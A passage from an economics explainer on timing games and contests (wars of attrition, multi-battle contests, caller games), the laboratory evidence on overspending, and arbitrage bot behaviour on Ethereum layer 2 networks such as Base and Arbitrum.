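No pair of fixed dates is an equilibrium. If the dates differ, the player who moves first could earn more by waiting slightly longer and still be first. If the dates are the same, each player has a 50% chance of the penalty and could avoid it by moving slightly earlier. The same argument rules out atoms, which are dates that both players choose with positive probability. Players must therefore spread their dates over an interval, and this interval must end at the deadline, because a player who was sure to be last would keep earning by waiting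 until then.

Suppose each shop earns $1 a day, the deadline is day 10, the penalty is $4, and income doesn't change when the rival moves. Waiting another day earns $1, so it must also raise the expected penalty by $1. Each shop must therefore move with probability 1/4 per day, and these probabilities add up to 1 over four days. Each shop chooses its date uniformly at random between day 6 and day 10.

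A shop that moves on day 6 is certain to be first, so it earns $6 and avoids the penalty. A shop that waits until day 10 earns $10 and pays the $4 penalty, which also leaves it with $6. By the indifference principle, each shop's expected payoff is $6. A shop that moves on the earliest date in the support now has six days of safe income, just as the earliest advertisement in the game with one free attempt gets free visibility.

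Competition still costs each shop $4 on average, $2 from moving before the deadline and $2 from penalties. If both could make a binding promise to move on day 10, each would expect to earn $8, which is $10 less a 50% chance of the $4 penalty. A non-binding promise would fail because either shop would move slightly earlier.

If a shop's income doubles once its rival has moved, waiting becomes more attractive. The shops then start moving at day 7.23 instead of day 6, and each expects $7.23. A higher penalty makes waiting less attractive. If income does not double, a $9 penalty makes the shops start at day 1 and expect $1 each, and the expected payoff approaches zero as the penalty approaches $10. Stańczak and Struski prove that there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium as long as the penalty is low enough that the shops start after day 0.

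The penalty may also depend on how much stock is left. If the penalty grows as stock runs down and daily income stays constant, a smaller chance of being last offsets a day's income, so each shop's rate of moving falls towards the deadline.

The equilibrium depends on players committing to a date. Once a rival has moved, the remaining shop has already incurred the penalty and wants to keep selling for as long as possible. Stańczak and Struski show that the equilibrium still holds if changing the date is expensive enough, but may not if players can change it for free.

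### Contests in several battles

Two equal players in a single Tullock lottery each keep a quarter of the prize. The model of Deng and colleagues gives the share they keep when a series of such battles decides the winner.

Both players see each result before the next battle. The sequence of results determines the overall winner, who receives the prize. A player's stake in a battle is the difference between the player's expected payoff after winning it and after losing it. If each battle is a Tullock lottery and the players' stakes are a and b, the first player wins with probability a/(a + b) and keeps a share (a/(a + b))² of the stake a.

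Whenever the contest could end after L battles, this gives an upper limit on spending. In any battle, the player with the larger stake keeps at least a quarter of it. Deng and colleagues use this to show that the players' combined payoff before a battle is more than a quarter of their combined payoff after either result. Now follow the shortest route to victory backwards from the end, where the combined payoff is the whole prize, v. Each step back divides it by at most four, so the players keep more than (1/4)^L of the prize at the start and spend less than

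v(1 − (1/4)^L).

For other versions of the battle, the quarter becomes whatever share an equal player keeps in a single fight.

As L grows, the limit approaches the whole prize, but actual spending in a tug-of-war does not. The table gives total spending on a $10 prize, calculated from Deng and colleagues' equations for the simple lottery. The last column is for a contest in which a player must win that many battles in a row.

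| Lead or run needed | Upper limit | Tug-of-war | Wins in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $9.38 | $6.28 | $6.84 |
| 3 | $9.84 | $6.32 | $7.82 |
| 5 | $9.99 | $6.32 | $8.73 |
| 10 | just under $10 | $6.32 | $9.43 |

Making the tug-of-war longer than three wins adds almost nothing, because a small lead is nearly decisive however far away the finish is. If winning requires a lead of ten, the winner of the first battle has an expected payoff of $7.16 and the loser 6 cents. The leader's stake in the next battle is more than four times the loser's, so the leader wins it 81% of the time. The leader's chance of winning the next battle rises to 98% with a lead of two and 99.98% with a lead of three. Neither player spends much in the rest of the contest, and more than half of all the money goes into the first battle.

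Deng and colleagues attribute this discouragement to a property they call exchangeability: only the numbers of wins and losses matter, not their order. An early win then counts as much as a late one and is never lost. A best-of-many series is also exchangeable, and spending there doesn't approach the full prize either. A contest that requires a run of wins is not exchangeable, and a player who has won three battles in a row still loses the next one 18% of the time.

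They also show that players use up nearly the whole prize if and only if each player is almost certain to reach a nearly hopeless position at some point in the contest. Suppose that, with probability 99%, Ann will at some point reach a position worth less than 1% of the prize to her. The contest can't be worth more than about 2% of the prize to her at the start, because there is only a 1% chance that she avoids such a position. If the same is true of Bob, they must together spend at least 96% of the prize. A long tug-of-war can meet this condition if it may return to the start after any battle, as when a new technology wipes out an established firm's lead.

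### Prizes by order of stopping

The war of attrition rewards whoever stops last, but some contests reward a place in the middle. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, consider a radio station that gives concert tickets to a particular caller, such as the seventy-seventh. Their model allows any rewards for stopping first, second, third and so on. Waiting is costly, nobody can see who has stopped, and players who stop at the same instant are ranked at random.

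Suppose three people compete for a $10 prize that goes to the second caller, and waiting costs $1 a minute. If each rival has already called with probability g, a player who calls now wins with probability 2g(1 − g), the chance that exactly one rival has called. This chance rises with g at first, so the players call gradually, as in a war of attrition. It would peak at g = 1/2, after five minutes, and then fall. Nobody would pay to wait while it fell, so everyone still waiting would have to call at once.

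But the rush happens before the peak, because a player who joined it at g = 1/2 would win only a third of the time, while a player who called just before it would win half the time. It happens at g = 1/4, after 3 minutes 45 seconds, when joining the rush and calling just before it both give a 3/8 chance of winning. By then each player has spent $3.75 on waiting, which equals their expected winnings, so the expected payoff is zero.

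This rush is an atom, which can't occur in symmetric equilibria of the basic war of attrition or the hidden-opportunity game. It can occur here because moving slightly earlier doesn't improve a player's chance of being second, and moving later means being last.

The game also has a second symmetric equilibrium, in which all three players call immediately. Each is second with probability 1/3 and has spent nothing, so each expects $3.33. No one gains by waiting, because a player who waited would be third and get nothing. Expected payoffs can therefore be positive even when the players are identical, use the same strategy and have to pay for waiting.

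If the first and third callers each receive $10 and the second gets nothing, the game has only one equilibrium of the kind Park and Smith study. Each player calls immediately with probability 3/4, and otherwise at a random time in the next 3 minutes 45 seconds. Each player's expected payoff is $6.25, so together they waste only $1.25 of the $20 on average.

Longer lists of rewards can produce gradual stopping both before and after a rush. Take four players, with $20 for the second to stop, $10 for the fourth and nothing for the first or third. In one equilibrium, the players stop gradually for about eight minutes, until each has stopped with probability 22%. A rush then raises that probability to 92%, and anyone left stops gradually before minute 10. Each player's expected payoff is zero, because the four together spend the full $30 on average. In the other equilibrium, each player stops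 immediately with probability 6/7, and anyone left stops gradually within 2 minutes 39 seconds. Each player expects $7.35, and together they spend only 61 cents on average.

Park and Smith find the equilibria of all such games by looking at how the expected reward changes as more players stop. Players can stop gradually only while the reward is rising, since a higher reward has to make up for the wait. Where the reward would fall, several players stop at once in a rush, which skips that stretch. The rush must be large enough for its average reward to equal the reward for stopping just before it and, if anyone is left, just after it. The number of times the list of rewards switches between rising and falling limits how many phases there can be. In the four-player list, the rewards rise, fall and rise again, which allows at most three phases.

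How the game starts determines each player's expected payoff. If the players begin by stopping gradually, each expects the reward for stopping first, because a player who stops immediately receives it. In a war of attrition, this reward is zero. If they begin with a rush, each expects the average reward of those who join it. The waiting cost affects how long the game lasts but not the expected payoff.

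These results exclude equilibria in which everybody waits through a silent period only because the others do. If players can coordinate on such a period, the three callers could also all call at minute 2, when each would expect $3.33 minus the $2 spent on waiting, or $1.33. They could do the same at any shared time up to 3 minutes 20 seconds, so the expected payoff could be anything from zero to $3.33.

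## Laboratory tests of the zero-payoff prediction

Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar and the two highest bidders both pay their bids. Suppose Ann bids 95 cents and Bob bids $1. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents. If she bids $1.05 and Bob stops, she loses 5 cents. Bob then faces the same choice, so the bids can go well above a dollar. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes Shubik's advice to play the game with a large crowd at a party, where people don't start calculating until it's too late.

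Bidding more than a dollar can make sense. Going from 95 cents to $1.05 costs Ann another 10 cents, which is worth it if Bob then stops at least 10% of the time. As in the war of attrition, players who follow an equilibrium sometimes pay more than the prize is worth. Shubik conjectured that they could also pay more than it's worth on average. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that this can't happen in any subgame perfect equilibrium. In some equilibria, two bidders use up everything they could have gained, while in others three bidders keep overtaking one another and each expects a profit.

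A few expensive auctions at a party therefore aren't enough to tell whether people spend more than theory predicts. Testing this requires averaging over many contests, so experimenters have volunteers play repeatedly for money. The experiments below cover the all-pay auction and the war of attrition, but not the hidden-opportunity game.

### Total spending in all-pay auctions

Lugovskyy, Puzzello and Tucker (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Overdissipation in the All Pay Auction*, had 144 students in New Zealand play 60 rounds each in groups of four. The prize was 1,000 francs, an experimental currency that the students exchanged for dollars at the end. After each round, they saw all four bids. In every equilibrium of this auction, each player's expected payoff is zero and the four bids add up to 1,000 francs on average.

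A third of the students met new opponents every round, and another third stayed in the same group throughout. The rest also stayed in one group but could bid as little as −1,000, which meant receiving 1,000 francs. This lowers the range of bids by 1,000 without changing the strategic problem. The table adds 1,000 back to their bids, so the prediction is 1,000 in every cell.

| Rounds | New opponents | Same group | Same group, negative bids allowed |
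|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 2,146 | 1,769 | 1,631 |
| 11–20 | 1,652 | 1,368 | 1,400 |
| 21–30 | 1,607 | 1,421 | 1,237 |
| 31–40 | 1,228 | 1,247 | 1,110 |
| 41–50 | 1,331 | 1,273 | 1,214 |
| 51–60 | 1,248 | 1,158 | 998 |

At first, groups with changing members spent more than twice the value of the prize, so each player lost an average of 287 francs a round. By the last ten rounds, the average loss had fallen to 62 francs. Only the groups that could make negative bids ended up spending the predicted total.

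Lugovskyy and colleagues compare their results with two earlier experiments. In Gneezy and Smorodinsky (2006), fixed groups of four to twelve players bid for ten rounds. The groups of four spent 94% more than the prize on average, and their total exceeded the prize in 84% of rounds. Davis and Reilly (1998) ran sequences of 15 rounds with four active bidders. Their players also overspent, though less if they had taken part in an earlier session.

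With only two bidders, Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) found no significant overspending. Their players met a new opponent in each of 30 rounds. Lugovskyy and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the result: the two-bidder game has only one equilibrium, the players could spend only slightly more than the prize was worth each round, and they had more practice than players in other experiments at the time. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because the groups of four in New Zealand were still overspending after 50 rounds.

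Overspending is also common in contests where theory predicts a profit for the players. *Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) lists ten experiments on contests like Tullock's lottery, seven of which found significant overspending. *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews the wider literature, including experiments on sabotage, collusion and contests between groups.

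### Total spending in wars of attrition

Hörisch and Kirchkamp compared the two games with 282 people in Mannheim, who played in pairs for a prize of 100 points, worth half a euro. Most played 24 rounds. Each player had a private cost per second, drawn at random each round, so the theory doesn't predict a payoff of zero. When costs are uniformly distributed between 2.2 and 4.4 points per second, a pair should spend about 81 points on average in either game, leaving each player a profit of about 10.

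The experimenters ran the war of attrition in two ways. In one, players watched a clock and their rising costs until one of them pressed a button to stop. In the other, players entered a maximum time in advance, and the computer calculated the result immediately. The table shows how bids and revenue differed from equilibrium when costs were between 2.2 and 4.4 points.

| Game | Players | Bids | Revenue |
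|---|---|---|---|
| War of attrition with a running clock | 82 | 18% lower | 21% lower |
| War of attrition with times set in advance | 50 | 8% lower | 11% lower |
| All-pay auction | 44 | 13% higher | 4% lower |

With the running clock, both bids and revenue were significantly below equilibrium, but when players set their times in advance, only revenue was. Hörisch and Kirchkamp describe the bids in the all-pay auction as overbidding, but neither bids nor revenue in that game differed significantly from equilibrium. Their result therefore agrees with the earlier finding that pairs spend roughly the predicted amount in all-pay auctions.

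The players in the war of attrition might have been cooperating by quitting early, since most of them faced the same opponent for six rounds. To check this, the experimenters had 36 people play against a new opponent each round. These players quit just as early.

Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, found behaviour much closer to equilibrium. They had 190 people play 20 rounds in random pairs, which makes 1,900 contests. The paper's figure of 3,800 counts each contest once for each player. Each pair represented two firms in a market that was usually too small for both. A firm earned 100 points a second while it shared the market and 400 once it was alone, minus a private cost per second. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second.

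In equilibrium, the firm with the higher cost leaves first. In the last ten rounds, it did so in 76% of cases, while the firm with the lower cost left first in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before anyone left. The median difference between the actual and predicted exit times was zero, and average earnings did not differ significantly from the equilibrium prediction. These figures cover only rounds that lasted long enough for the predicted exit to happen.

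Players also left sooner when the range of costs was wider, as the theory predicts. When costs ranged from 95 to 405, fewer than 2% of firms could make a profit while sharing the market, compared with about 14% when costs ranged from 40 to 460. Firms that can do so have no reason to leave, so waiting for a rival to go is less attractive when there are more of them.

Both experiments test the reasoning behind the zero-payoff result, in which players stay until another moment of waiting costs as much as the chance of winning is worth. Because costs were private, neither experiment tests whether identical players in a war of attrition have an expected payoff of exactly zero.

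Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) studied a related game with known costs, in which three players wait for one of them to volunteer for a task that benefits them all. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, one particular player volunteers at once. Oprea and colleagues report that this player volunteered only 41% of the time. People therefore don't reliably settle on an equilibrium in which one player gives way immediately, even when that player can be identified from the theory.

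### The distribution of bids and times

Average spending could match the prize even if the bids had the wrong distribution. In the symmetric equilibrium with four bidders and a prize of 1,000 francs, 22% of bids should be below 10 francs. In the New Zealand experiment, students bid exactly zero 24% of the time when their opponents changed and 31% of the time in fixed groups, so the share of players who effectively stayed out was not far from the prediction. Lugovskyy and colleagues suggest that some of the zeros in fixed groups may have been invitations to collude, since some students bid zero several times in a row and gave up when the others didn't follow.

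The high bids fit the theory less well. No equilibrium allows a bid above 1,000, but some students kept making such bids until the end of the experiment. Gneezy and Smorodinsky's players also made them, but no player did so more than once or after the fifth round.

In symmetric equilibria with two to four bidders, total bids should exceed the prize in 44% to 50% of rounds. With changing opponents, they exceeded it in 88% of the first ten rounds and 58% of the last ten. In fixed groups, the share fell from 74% to 51%.

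Players in some other all-pay experiments mostly bid either very low or very high. When bidders have equal, known values, bids in the symmetric equilibrium do not cluster near the top of the range.

When players have different private costs, the theory predicts a particular bid for each cost. Müller and Schotter (2007) tested this in an all-pay auction and found that bids dropped abruptly at a certain cost. Players with lower costs bid too much, and players with higher costs bid little or nothing. Hörisch and Kirchkamp fitted a step to each player's bids in their own experiment and found that almost as many steps went up as down. They concluded that many of the steps may be noise.

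They also found that most players in the war of attrition changed their bids too little when their costs changed. In the experiment by Oprea and colleagues, exit times followed the predicted curve closely, especially at high costs. But when one player leaves, the experiment can't show how much longer the other would have stayed, so the data cover only about the upper two-thirds of the range of costs. Neither experiment tests the exponential distribution of quitting times, which applies when costs are equal and known.

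### Whether practice helps

Practice clearly reduced overspending in the New Zealand auctions, but most of the fall came in the first 30 rounds. With changing opponents, total spending was 1,228 francs in rounds 31 to 40 and 1,248 in the last ten, so it's hard to say whether these groups would have reached 1,000 with more time. Only three sessions had changing opponents, too few for the test to confirm even the large fall from the early rounds.

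In the Mannheim experiment, Hörisch and Kirchkamp found no significant trend over the rounds in any version of either game, so the players in the war of attrition did not learn to stay longer.

One reason for slow learning may be that mistakes cost little. The instructions for the fixed groups in New Zealand set an exchange rate of 5,275 francs to the dollar, so each prize was worth about 19 New Zealand cents. By the last ten rounds, the average loss in those groups was 40 francs a round, or less than one cent. Most of the typical exit times that Oprea and colleagues observed would likewise have cost a player less than 5% of the equilibrium payoff.

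A zero-payoff equilibrium also gives players little to learn from. All of Ann's equilibrium bids earn the same on average, so she can't learn from her results how often to make each one. If her opponents overspend, her best response is to bid zero. When enough players learn this, total spending falls and bidding becomes profitable again.

### Explanations for spending too much

Players may enjoy winning. If everyone values beating the others at an extra $2, bidders for a $10 prize should treat it as worth $12 and spend $12 in total. This could explain bids above $10, which make no sense for someone who cares only about money. But the extra value should raise spending to $12 with any number of bidders and should also prolong wars of attrition. Pairs in all-pay auctions don't clearly overspend, and the pairs in Mannheim quit their wars of attrition too early. To explain the first ten rounds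 in New Zealand, the students' enjoyment of winning would have to be worth more to them than the prize, and most of it would have to wear off with practice.

In a survey after the experiment, the New Zealand students' answers suggested that they were motivated by spite, revenge, fairness and a wish to do better than the others. Revenge is unlikely to be the main motive. The computer gave some students a new group every round and reshuffled the labels on the bids. These students had little chance to take revenge, yet they spent more overall than students in fixed groups.

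Errors better explain the difference between pairs and larger groups. Players can't bid less than zero, so when most bids should be low, mistakes are more likely to raise them than to lower them. As an extreme case, suppose each player chooses any amount between zero and $10 with equal probability, and so bids $5 on average. Two players would then spend an average of $10 in total, the same as in equilibrium, where they would also bid this way. Four would spend an average of $20, twice the value of the prize and close to what the New Zealand groups spent at first.

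In Anderson, Goeree and Holt's (1998) model, players make better bids more often but still make mistakes. The model fits Davis and Reilly's data and predicts that overspending increases with the number of bidders. Gneezy and Smorodinsky tested this prediction by varying group size, and according to Lugovskyy and colleagues, overspending in the later rounds did not depend on the number of bidders. Errors can therefore explain much of the early overspending, but the model doesn't fully explain what remains after practice.

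Lugovskyy and colleagues also thought that participants in an auction experiment might feel that bidding zero means not taking part. They tested this by allowing negative bids, since a player who enters −1,000 is still making an active choice and receives money for it. With negative bids allowed, players chose the lowest possible bid 44% of the time, compared with 31% when the lowest bid was zero. Average total spending over all 60 rounds was 1,265 francs with negative bids and 1,373 without them, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

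Feeling obliged to take part may therefore explain some of the overspending. But the groups that could make negative bids also started with 5,000 francs instead of 65,000, because they could expect to earn money each round. The smaller balance may have made them more careful, as limited budgets may have done in the experiment by Potters and colleagues.

### Explanations for spending too little

Risk aversion lowers total spending in the all-pay auction, so it can't explain why groups overspend, but it may help explain the Mannheim results. Hörisch and Kirchkamp calculated that, with the costs in their experiment, risk aversion should reduce revenue more in the war of attrition than in the all-pay auction, and revenue was lower in the war of attrition. However, risk aversion doesn't explain why the running clock made a difference. Choosing a time in advance and waiting until that time to press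 a button are the same strategy, so a risk-averse player should do equally well with either. Hörisch and Kirchkamp do not know why players gave up sooner when they could watch their costs rise.

Loss aversion, which means that losses matter more to people than gains of the same size, also reduces spending. Suppose two players bid for a $10 prize, and each dollar lost counts as much as two dollars gained. For a bid of x to be worth making, the chance H of winning must satisfy

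H(10 − x) = 2x(1 − H), so H = 2x/(10 + x).

A $5 bid must now win two-thirds of the time instead of half. Players can win that often only if their rivals bid less. The average bid falls from $5 to $3.86, and the two players together spend $7.73.

Oprea and colleagues tested for loss aversion by describing the same costs in two ways. In half the sessions, players started with 25,000 points and saw their balance fall while they shared the market at a loss. In the other half, they received income while they stayed but could earn more by leaving. A loss-averse player should leave sooner in the first version. Exit times did not differ significantly between the two, though when costs varied widely, players who saw their balance fall seemed to stay slightly longer.

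People may also care less about each extra dollar as a gain or loss grows, which makes them cautious about gains but willing to gamble over losses. This could explain why some players avoid bids in the middle of the range. Suppose two players value gains and losses by their square roots. A $1 bid for a $10 prize then offers a gain that feels like 3 and a loss that feels like 1, so it must win 25% of the time to break even, instead of 10%. In equilibrium, a quarter of all bids must therefore be below $1 and, by the same calculation, another quarter above $9. The average bid is still $5, so together the two players spend the value of the prize on average.

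## Arbitrage bots on Ethereum's layer 2 networks

None of these experiments covers the hidden-opportunity game, but trading bots on some blockchains play something close to it every few seconds, and those blockchains record their attempts publicly.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared public record of transactions, on which people can also run programs. A layer 2 network is a cheaper network built on top of it, which carries out transactions itself and regularly posts a summary to Ethereum. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are three of the largest.

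### How a trade opens a price gap

Many exchanges on these networks are programs that hold a pool of two currencies and set the price from the amounts in the pool. Suppose two pools each hold 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, and $200,000 in digital dollars, so ether costs $2,000 in both. Under the simplest pricing rule, the product of the two amounts must stay the same after every trade. If a user buys 5 ether from the first pool, 95 ether remain, so the pool must now hold about $210,526. The user pays about $10,526, and the price in that pool rises to about $2,216 while the price in the second pool stays at $2,000.

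A trader can now buy 2.5 ether from the second pool for $5,128 and sell them to the first for $5,398, a profit of $270 before fees. Both pools then hold 97.5 ether and have the same price, so no profit is left for the next trader. The first transaction after the user's trade therefore earns the whole profit, and one placed just before the user's trade earns nothing.

*SoK* (Mancino and Sevim, 2026) uses the term back-running for placing a transaction immediately after someone else's. The trade above is a cyclic arbitrage because it starts and ends with the same currency. A bot can do both halves of the trade in a single transaction. If there is no profit, the transaction stops and the bot loses only the fee.

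### Why bots send attempts blindly

On Ethereum itself, many pending transactions wait in a public list, and a new block of transactions appears every 12 seconds. A bot can spot a large trade in the list, work out the arbitrage and submit it through a service that drops transactions that would fail.

On layer 2 networks, only a single operator, called the sequencer, can see pending transactions before it publishes them. Base and Optimism traditionally published a block every two seconds. The hidden-opportunity game was designed to describe these conditions. Bots respond by submitting arbitrage attempts without knowing whether an opportunity exists, and each attempt reads the pool prices when it runs.

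| Hidden-opportunity game | Layer 2 network |
|---|---|
| The prize | Profit from closing a price gap |
| The unseen time at which it appears | The moment a user's trade opens the gap |
| One period | The time between two publications by the sequencer |
| An attempt | A transaction that trades only if it finds a profit |
| The attempt cost | The transaction fee, plus any cost of sending it |
| The winner | The first bot transaction after the user's trade |

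The cost of sending can matter even when fees are low. Mazorra and colleagues give the example of networks that limit the number of requests per connection, so a trader has to open new connections to send more.

The game and the networks differ most in how they order transactions. Arbitrum has traditionally handled transactions in order of arrival, as the game assumes, but Base and Optimism put those with higher fees first. Base usually orders transactions with equal fees by arrival time. The game still applies there if bots can predict the fee on the user's trade and match it, which Mazorra and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption in most cases. But a bot can also offer a low fee to land near the end of the block, after most of the trades that open gaps.

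If the expected prize in a period is v and each attempt costs c, the game predicts a total of between v/c − 1 and v/c attempts. For example, if the average block offers $1 of arbitrage profit and an attempt costs 2 cents, bots should make 49 to 50 attempts per block. The average includes the many blocks that offer no profit.

### How much capacity the bots use

Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, measured arbitrage attempts from August 2023 to May 2025. A failed attempt is hard to recognise on its own, so they started from successes. They looked for transactions with at least two trades, where each trade sold what the previous one had bought and the last returned to the starting currency. The sender also had to gain in at least one currency and lose in none. They then identified the program behind each transaction, removed ordinary trading services,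 and counted everything else the remaining programs did.

In the first quarter of 2025, these bots used 51% of all gas on Base, 55% on Optimism and 7% on Arbitrum. Gas is the unit in which these networks measure computing work. Nearly all of the bots' gas on Base and Optimism went to attempts that made no trade. The bots paid only 23% of the fees on Base and 17% on Optimism, because they offered less per unit of gas than other users.

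Of the bots' transactions that contacted an exchange, 6.3% led to a trade on Base, 12% on Optimism and 52.6% on Arbitrum, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum itself. One bot on Optimism sent identical instructions almost 8 million times and traded about once every 970 attempts.

The differences between networks are broadly what one would expect from v/c. After an upgrade in March 2024 made layer 2 transactions much cheaper, these bots paid a median fee per unit of gas 20 times as high on Arbitrum, which had a minimum fee, as on Optimism. On Base, which also raised its capacity, *Blockspace Under Pressure* reports that the gas used by speculative attempts grew 184-fold between the upgrade and June 2025, while other use grew 11-fold. But Arbitrum also published blocks about every quarter of a second and ordered transactions by arrival, which rewarded speed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect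 of fees.

Solmaz and colleagues also tested whether ether's price and volatility and other users' trading could explain daily changes in the bots' activity. These factors explained 34% of the variation in successful arbitrage on Base and 58% on Optimism, but only 7% and 2% of the variation in total attempts. The game may still be consistent with these results, because attempts in it depend on the value players expect, and a bot that can't foresee a busy day has no reason to send more attempts on it. But v/c is more useful for predicting long-run averages than single days.

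### Three kinds of bot on Base

Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, counted 21.4 million successful arbitrages on Base between June 2025 and February 2026, and 986 million failed attempts by the same bots, or about 46 failures for every success.

To find out which bots produced the failures, the study sampled up to 50 successful transactions per bot per week and compared the pools each transaction checked with the pools it traded in. One group of bots chooses a route through the pools in advance and trades at once. A second group chooses a route in advance but checks that it is still profitable before trading, or possibly searches among a very small number of pools. A third group checks many pools and picks a route while the transaction is running. The costs in the table include fees on failed attempts and are calculated at $3,000 per ether.

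| Kind of bot | Successes | Failures | Failures per success | Fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trades at once | 7.7 million | 23.6 million | 3 | $0.29 |
| Checks a route first | 8.8 million | 27.6 million | 3 | $0.14 |
| Searches many pools | 4.9 million | 934.3 million | 192 | $0.76 |

The searching bots made 95% of the failed attempts but only 23% of the successful arbitrages. They most resemble the players in the hidden-opportunity game, since they send transactions without knowing whether there is anything to win. Many of the other bots react to price gaps they have already seen and fail when a gap closes before they reach it.

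The 192 failures per success can't confirm the v/c prediction by themselves, because any number of failures would fit some cost per attempt. This number fits if an attempt cost about 1/193 of the profit from a success. Based on the fees, if the searching bots' costs used up everything they won, their average success must have brought in about 76 cents. Wu and Öz recorded how many dollars the bots traded, not how much they gained, so their data don't show whether the average success brought in that amount.

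Their model can't settle the question either, because it assumes that bots enter the market until expected profits are zero. They use it to predict which kinds of bot will survive when the network changes its rules, and Base made two such changes while they were collecting data.

### Shorter periods

On 7 July 2025, Base began publishing sub-blocks every 200 milliseconds within its two-second blocks. In the game, this replaces one period with ten shorter ones. Suppose a two-second block offers an expected profit of 50 times the cost of an attempt, so bots make 49 to 50 attempts. Each sub-block then offers five times the cost and attracts four to five attempts, or 40 to 50 per block. Shorter periods should therefore reduce the total number of attempts only slightly if attempts are cheap. They make a large difference only when the expected profit in each sub-block is close to the cost of one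 attempt.

The number of failed attempts by searching bots hardly changed, going from 68.4 million in the four weeks before the switch to 70.5 million in the four weeks after it. The number of searching bots fell from 782 to 157, but the average number of failures per active bot each week rose from about 72,000 to 315,000. This also agrees with the game, where the total hardly depends on the number of players.

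Wu and Öz attribute the exits to the limited capacity of the early sub-blocks, which leaves less room for transactions that need a lot of computation. The bots that disappeared had typically read 57 pieces of pool data before trading, while those that survived cut their reading from 39 to 12. The average success rate of bots that traded immediately rose from 36% to 44%, probably because they were using more recent prices.

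Other changes in bot activity make the effect of the switch hard to isolate. Many searching bots had already left in June as a boom in AI-related tokens faded. In the week after the four-week comparison, failed attempts fell by a quarter and the gas they used almost halved, mainly because a few very active bots stopped or cut back.

### New tokens and a rising minimum fee

In September 2025, two newly launched tokens created many price gaps. Over four weeks, 504 searching bots were active on Base, and 464 of them appeared only in those weeks. Together the 504 made 147 million failed attempts, compared with roughly 20 million in a typical week. The game predicts such a rise when v increases, but it takes the number of players as fixed, so it does not account for the newcomers.

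Base then raised c by introducing a minimum fee of 200,000 wei per unit of gas on 4 December (a wei is a billionth of a billionth of an ether) and increasing it in four further steps to 5 million wei on 19 February 2026. In the game, a higher cost proportionally reduces the number of attempts and leaves total spending almost unchanged, so each remaining attempt has to win more on average.

The share of active bots that searched many pools fell from 22% to 8%. The survivors' trading volume per attempt rose from 36 to 87 cents around the first step, and from 46 cents to $1.31 around the last. Most of the bots that left had made many attempts for little value, but Wu and Öz found that bots that made many attempts could survive if their successes were large enough.

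According to *Blockspace Under Pressure*, speculative attempts used 28% less gas per day in February 2026 than in October 2025. A 25-fold rise in the minimum fee might suggest a much larger fall, but the highest minimum applied only for the last ten days of February, and many bots had already been paying more than the earlier minimums. The market was also quiet in late December and busy again in late January, so the data don't show how much of the fall was due to the fee.

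### Whether the bots make a profit

The best evidence on profits comes from Pahari, Messias and Torres's *There Will Be Spam* (2026), a study of Ethereum, Base and Optimism from September 2023 to July 2025. They classed a bot as speculative if none of its successful transactions contained the amounts to be traded, which suggests that it calculated them only while running. To find each bot's profit, they subtracted the fees on its successful and failed attempts from its earnings.

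| Arbitrage bots | Profitable before fees on failures | Profitable after them | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative, Base | 83.5% | 23.4% | −28 ether |
| Speculative, Optimism | 56.5% | 13.1% | −31 ether |
| Mixed strategy, Base | 84.2% | 46.0% | 1,437 ether |
| Mixed strategy, Optimism | 75.1% | 40.3% | 107 ether |

The speculative bots on Base lost a total of 28 ether over 8.5 million successful arbitrages, or about one cent per success at $3,000 an ether. If their costs were similar to the 76 cents per success that the searching bots studied by Wu and Öz paid later, they lost little more than 1% of what they spent. A total this close to zero is what the zero-payoff theorem predicts for the group as a whole.

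It's less clear that the theorem describes the individual bots. Identical players who kept drawing new random times should all have come out near zero in the long run, but about a quarter of the bots made money and the rest lost it. Many may not have lasted long enough for luck to average out. The figures are also for programs rather than traders. Solmaz and colleagues found 50 arbitrage programs on Base with identical code, which may all belong to one trader or group.

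The bots with a mixed strategy did much better and kept about 78 cents per successful trade on Base. Most of them calculate a trade in advance, then adjust or cancel it when the transaction runs. They seem to have an advantage over purely speculative bots, so the theorem may not apply here, since it covers only equal players.

Speculative bots also made a profit of 390 ether from liquidations on Base. In a liquidation, a bot repays part of a loan whose collateral has lost too much value and receives collateral at a discount in return. Pahari and colleagues describe speculative bots as unprofitable overall, but their figures support this only for arbitrage. With liquidations included, the speculative bots on Base gained 362 ether.

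In an online discussion of their paper, Wu and Öz suggested that bots on Base seem to keep "a big surplus" and pay the sequencer little. They didn't measure profits, but the earnings of the mixed-strategy bots are consistent with this.

All these profit figures leave out the cost of servers, connections and programmers, so a bot that breaks even on fees is losing money overall. They also leave out bots that never succeeded, because researchers find the bots through their successes. The studies don't test the schedule that the game predicts, in which a bot makes its first attempt at a random time and later ones at set intervals. A reader who replied to Wu and Öz examined four selected weeks of 2025 and found that most failed attempts came in bursts of three or more from one bot in the same block. The game predicts several attempts per period when attempts are cheap, but a transaction's place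 in a block sorted by fee doesn't reveal when the bot sent it.

### Selling a head start

In April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions the right to use an express lane for a short time. The winner's transactions get a 200-millisecond advantage over everyone else's. The winner can therefore wait until a price gap is visible and still arrive before a rival who reacts to it at the same moment.

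The holder can still lose to an attempt that someone sent blindly before the gap appeared. In the example from *TimeBoost and Backrunning*, the holder keeps 0.48 of each unit of value, and a single slower trader wins about half with blind attempts. According to the post, many equally fast traders would together spend the whole unit on fees.

If the holder instead faces many slower traders, who compete until none of them makes a profit, the post's formulas imply that blind attempts become more than twice as frequent. About 0.82 then goes to fees, leaving the holder only 0.18 from its head start.

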